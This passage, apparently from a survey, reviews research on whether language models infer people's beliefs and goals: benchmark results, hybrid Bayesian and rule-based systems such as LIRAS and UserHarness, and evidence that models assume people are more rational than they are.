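People scored only 26.26% on tasks as simple as fetching an apple, which suggests that the measure penalises sensible plans that differ from the reference. The low scores therefore do not show how often the models would have been useful. A second measure, in which GPT-4o rated the consistency of the reasoning out of ten, is too lenient. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.72 and people scored 8.19.

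The individual errors show that these models guessed from the room instead of the action. In one scene, a man in a wheelchair reaches for a cup that is too far away. GPT-4o answered that he wanted to open the refrigerator, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that he was hungry. In a kitchen, a model might predict that a person was about to clean when they were actually searching for something that someone else had taken. When the scene included dialogue, the open models improved markedly and sometimes outscored people.

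A helpful action does not prove that the model understood the person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system can succeed at correcting false beliefs by finding where the object ended up and handing it over, even if it misread what came before.

None of the models in *MindPower* is recent, but the newer GPT-5.4 also missed most of its chances to help in *MindHelper*. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most recent evidence, following belief inference through to finished tasks.

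The study has two settings. In simulated households, a model reads a full account of what happened and says where each person believes things are. It also directs people through whole tasks by giving them assignments and messages. In the calendar setting, five people must fit five meetings into sixteen slots at the lowest cost. Two of them learn that an appointment can't be moved, and either everyone hears about it or only a go-between does. The model has to write the plan that each person, including anyone who missed the news, would consider best.

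| Model | Household beliefs correct | Household tasks completed | Same, with beliefs supplied | Calendar beliefs correct | Calendar plans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 92.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
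| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 10.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

A model can clearly be good at inferring what people believe but bad at acting on it, or the reverse. On 91 matched calendar stories, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered all 455 sets of beliefs but wrote only 309 of the best plans. In the households, nearly every task was completed despite mediocre inferences about beliefs. A choice may depend on a single belief, so a model can get the rest wrong without any visible effect. The smallest model, given the correct beliefs, named the right place to look in all 218 test questions but completed only 8 of 40 tasks.

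The pattern of Claude's household errors matters for reading intent. Claude got 35.7% of the entries wrong when the person had learned nothing new and their belief should have stayed the same, but 7.6% when the person had learned something. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the reverse pattern, with error rates of 4.4% and 15.9% respectively.

The calendar scores also make the models look better than they are. In 96% of the cases, the plan that was best given all the facts was also best from the person's own point of view, so a model could ignore that point of view and still score well. The two plans differed in only 19 cases. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smallest models got none.

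Yin and colleagues ran each test once, with simulated people, and told the models what everyone was trying to achieve. The study therefore provides strong evidence about false beliefs but little about unknown goals.

### Letting a procedure check the model

If language models are good at suggesting what people might want but bad at keeping track of the evidence, it makes sense to divide the work. In hybrid systems, a language model proposes possible beliefs and goals, and an explicit procedure weighs or checks them. In AutoToM (2025), which interprets stories, the language model suggests which mental states matter, proposes possible values for each and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under them. A Bayesian calculation then combines the estimates. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. With GPT-4o, AutoToM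 averaged 82.43% over the five benchmarks that Qian and colleagues later used.

AutoToM needs a story in words. When Ying and colleagues tried it on mazes and streets by having another model describe the pictures first, the descriptions were too unreliable to use. Their own system, which judged the student's walk past the food trucks, is called Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS), and it skips the description in words. Suppose that it sees a few frames of the kitchen from above, with a note that someone moved the tea to the right-hand cupboard last week, while Sam was away. It would work as follows:

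1. The language model turns the note into a formal description of the kitchen: the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the possible actions, with their conditions and effects. If the description doesn't run as a program, the system tries again.
2. The language model describes Sam. It lists the possible goals (tea or coffee) and the possible beliefs about the cupboards, and states what Sam can see. If Sam could see everything, it would leave beliefs out.
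3. The same model reads each frame square by square and records where everything is. The system then takes each action to be the one most likely to lead from one frame to the next.
4. An extended version of SIPS calculates how probable each possible history of Sam's mind is.
5. The system adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which Sam wants tea, and returns the total.

The formula in the fourth step is

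P(m | s, a) ∝ P(m₀; s₀) ∏ₜ P(mₜ | sₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁) P(aₜ | mₜ, sₜ₋₁)

mₜ is Sam's mental state at step t, which can include goals, beliefs, rewards and the perceived cost of actions. m is the whole history of these mental states. As before, s and a are the states of the world and the actions. The first term on the right is the prior, the next keeps Sam's beliefs consistent with what Sam sees, and the last is the Boltzmann rule.

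LIRAS starts by giving every listed possibility the same probability. In this kitchen, that would make the answer useless, because an even chance of a mix-up leaves the probability of tea unchanged. The text that language models learn from may well contain useful information about how often people miss such changes, but LIRAS does not use it to set the starting probabilities.

The explicit calculation nevertheless makes a large difference. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's. All the methods except o3 used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model. In the third column, Gemini had the formal description but had to judge the probabilities itself. In the astronaut task, the observer sees someone walk across alien terrain and infers how much that person values certain packages and dislikes each kind of ground.

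| Judgement | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | With the formal description | Full LIRAS | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The formal description alone hardly helped. The designers, rather than the language model, also supplied the assumptions that people's beliefs fit what they have seen and that their actions are efficient apart from random noise, so systematic planning errors would cause LIRAS to make wrong inferences. It also cannot infer a goal that the language model left off the list. The comparison dates from 2025, and o3 has had several successors since.

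UserHarness replaces probabilities with rules. It goes through a story event by event and keeps a separate record of what each person could observe and therefore believes. When something changes, it updates the beliefs of those who see the change and leaves the beliefs of anyone absent as they were. It treats each possible answer as a claim and selects the one that best fits the record. The language model translates the story and checks the result, but its ability to override the rules is limited.

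Under this arrangement, GPT-5.4's average score over five benchmarks rose from 72.61% to 95.64%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 50.73% to 92.29%. Claude Opus scored highest, at 95.94%. When Qian and colleagues let the models freely overrule the rules, accuracy fell, because the models rejected many correct conclusions and failed to catch many wrong ones.

A version that used only rules, with no language model, correctly answered every question in ToMi, a well-known set of false-belief stories, and 91.33% of those in MMToM-QA. The researchers had refined these rules by looking at the test questions, though not the answers, and the rules scored only 6.75% on a benchmark with more varied stories. Even so, passing a test that a fixed list of rules can pass is poor evidence that a system understands people. The rules also assume that people notice and remember everything that happens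 in front of them.

### Crediting people with too much reason

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict how people would choose between gambles, then compared the predictions with a large set of real choices. They found a bias in the models' judgement. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people always take the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did.

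An observer with this bias interprets people's mistakes as intentional. Suppose an online shop adds an expensive warranty to every order unless the customer unticks a box. One customer in ten wants the warranty, and those customers leave the box ticked 95% of the time. A fifth of the others miss the box, but an assistant that overestimates how attentive people are assumes that only 2% do.

A customer now buys a kettle with the warranty. The assistant puts the probability that they wanted it at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.018), or about 0.84. With the realistic figure, it would be 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18), or about 0.35. The first estimate might lead the assistant to add warranties to future orders. It would then be treating the customer's oversight as a preference, and each further warranty they failed to notice would seem to confirm it.

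Liu and colleagues also found that the goals and preferences models infer from someone's decisions closely match those that people infer. People, like the models, expect others to be more rational than they really are. The models had apparently learned how people explain behaviour rather than how people behave, as one would expect from their training text. A high correlation with human judgements therefore shows only that a system interprets people's behaviour as other people do, including where other people are wrong.

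The bias has limits in humans, since volunteers in the study by Alanqary and colleagues readily recognised short-sighted plans in a maze. It is not known whether current models still show the bias, because the five models tested date from 2024 or earlier and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with 2026 models. The study by Yin and colleagues does not answer the question, because a person with a false belief can be perfectly rational.

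### Do models only match surface patterns?

Ullman's transparent-bag test raised the suspicion that language models recognise the wording of a familiar puzzle and repeat its usual answer. Later results partly support this. The models in *MindPower* predicted cleaning because the scene was a kitchen. In the mazes that Ying and colleagues used, o3's correlation with people's judgements was 0.73 when each key opened one door, but 0.52 when the instructions let players reuse keys, although the pictures were the same.

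But o3 did well with other changes that are just as unusual. Its correlation with people's judgements stayed at 0.73 when each door needed two keys, and was 0.79 when keys opened doors of a different colour. The correlations between two halves of the human group were 0.73 and 0.80 in those mazes, so o3 agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with one another. Few texts can have contained the answers to these puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger counterexample. Besides the 19 calendar cases, it correctly stated every belief that people held after walking a prescribed route, in all 35 households. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 got no household entirely right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got about two thirds of them right.

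The objection is therefore no longer convincing as a claim about how all language models handle the beliefs of people in a story. It remains plausible for goals that a model has to infer from actions. On that task, models without outside help still score close to guessing, and nobody has published a success like Gemini's.

Matching patterns also does less harm when an action has a familiar cause. People have often told stories about salt in the sugar jar, so a model that merely repeats the usual explanation will get the man's intent right. The risk is greater when a familiar action has an unfamiliar cause, as when someone who wants tea opens the cupboard that has held coffee since last week.
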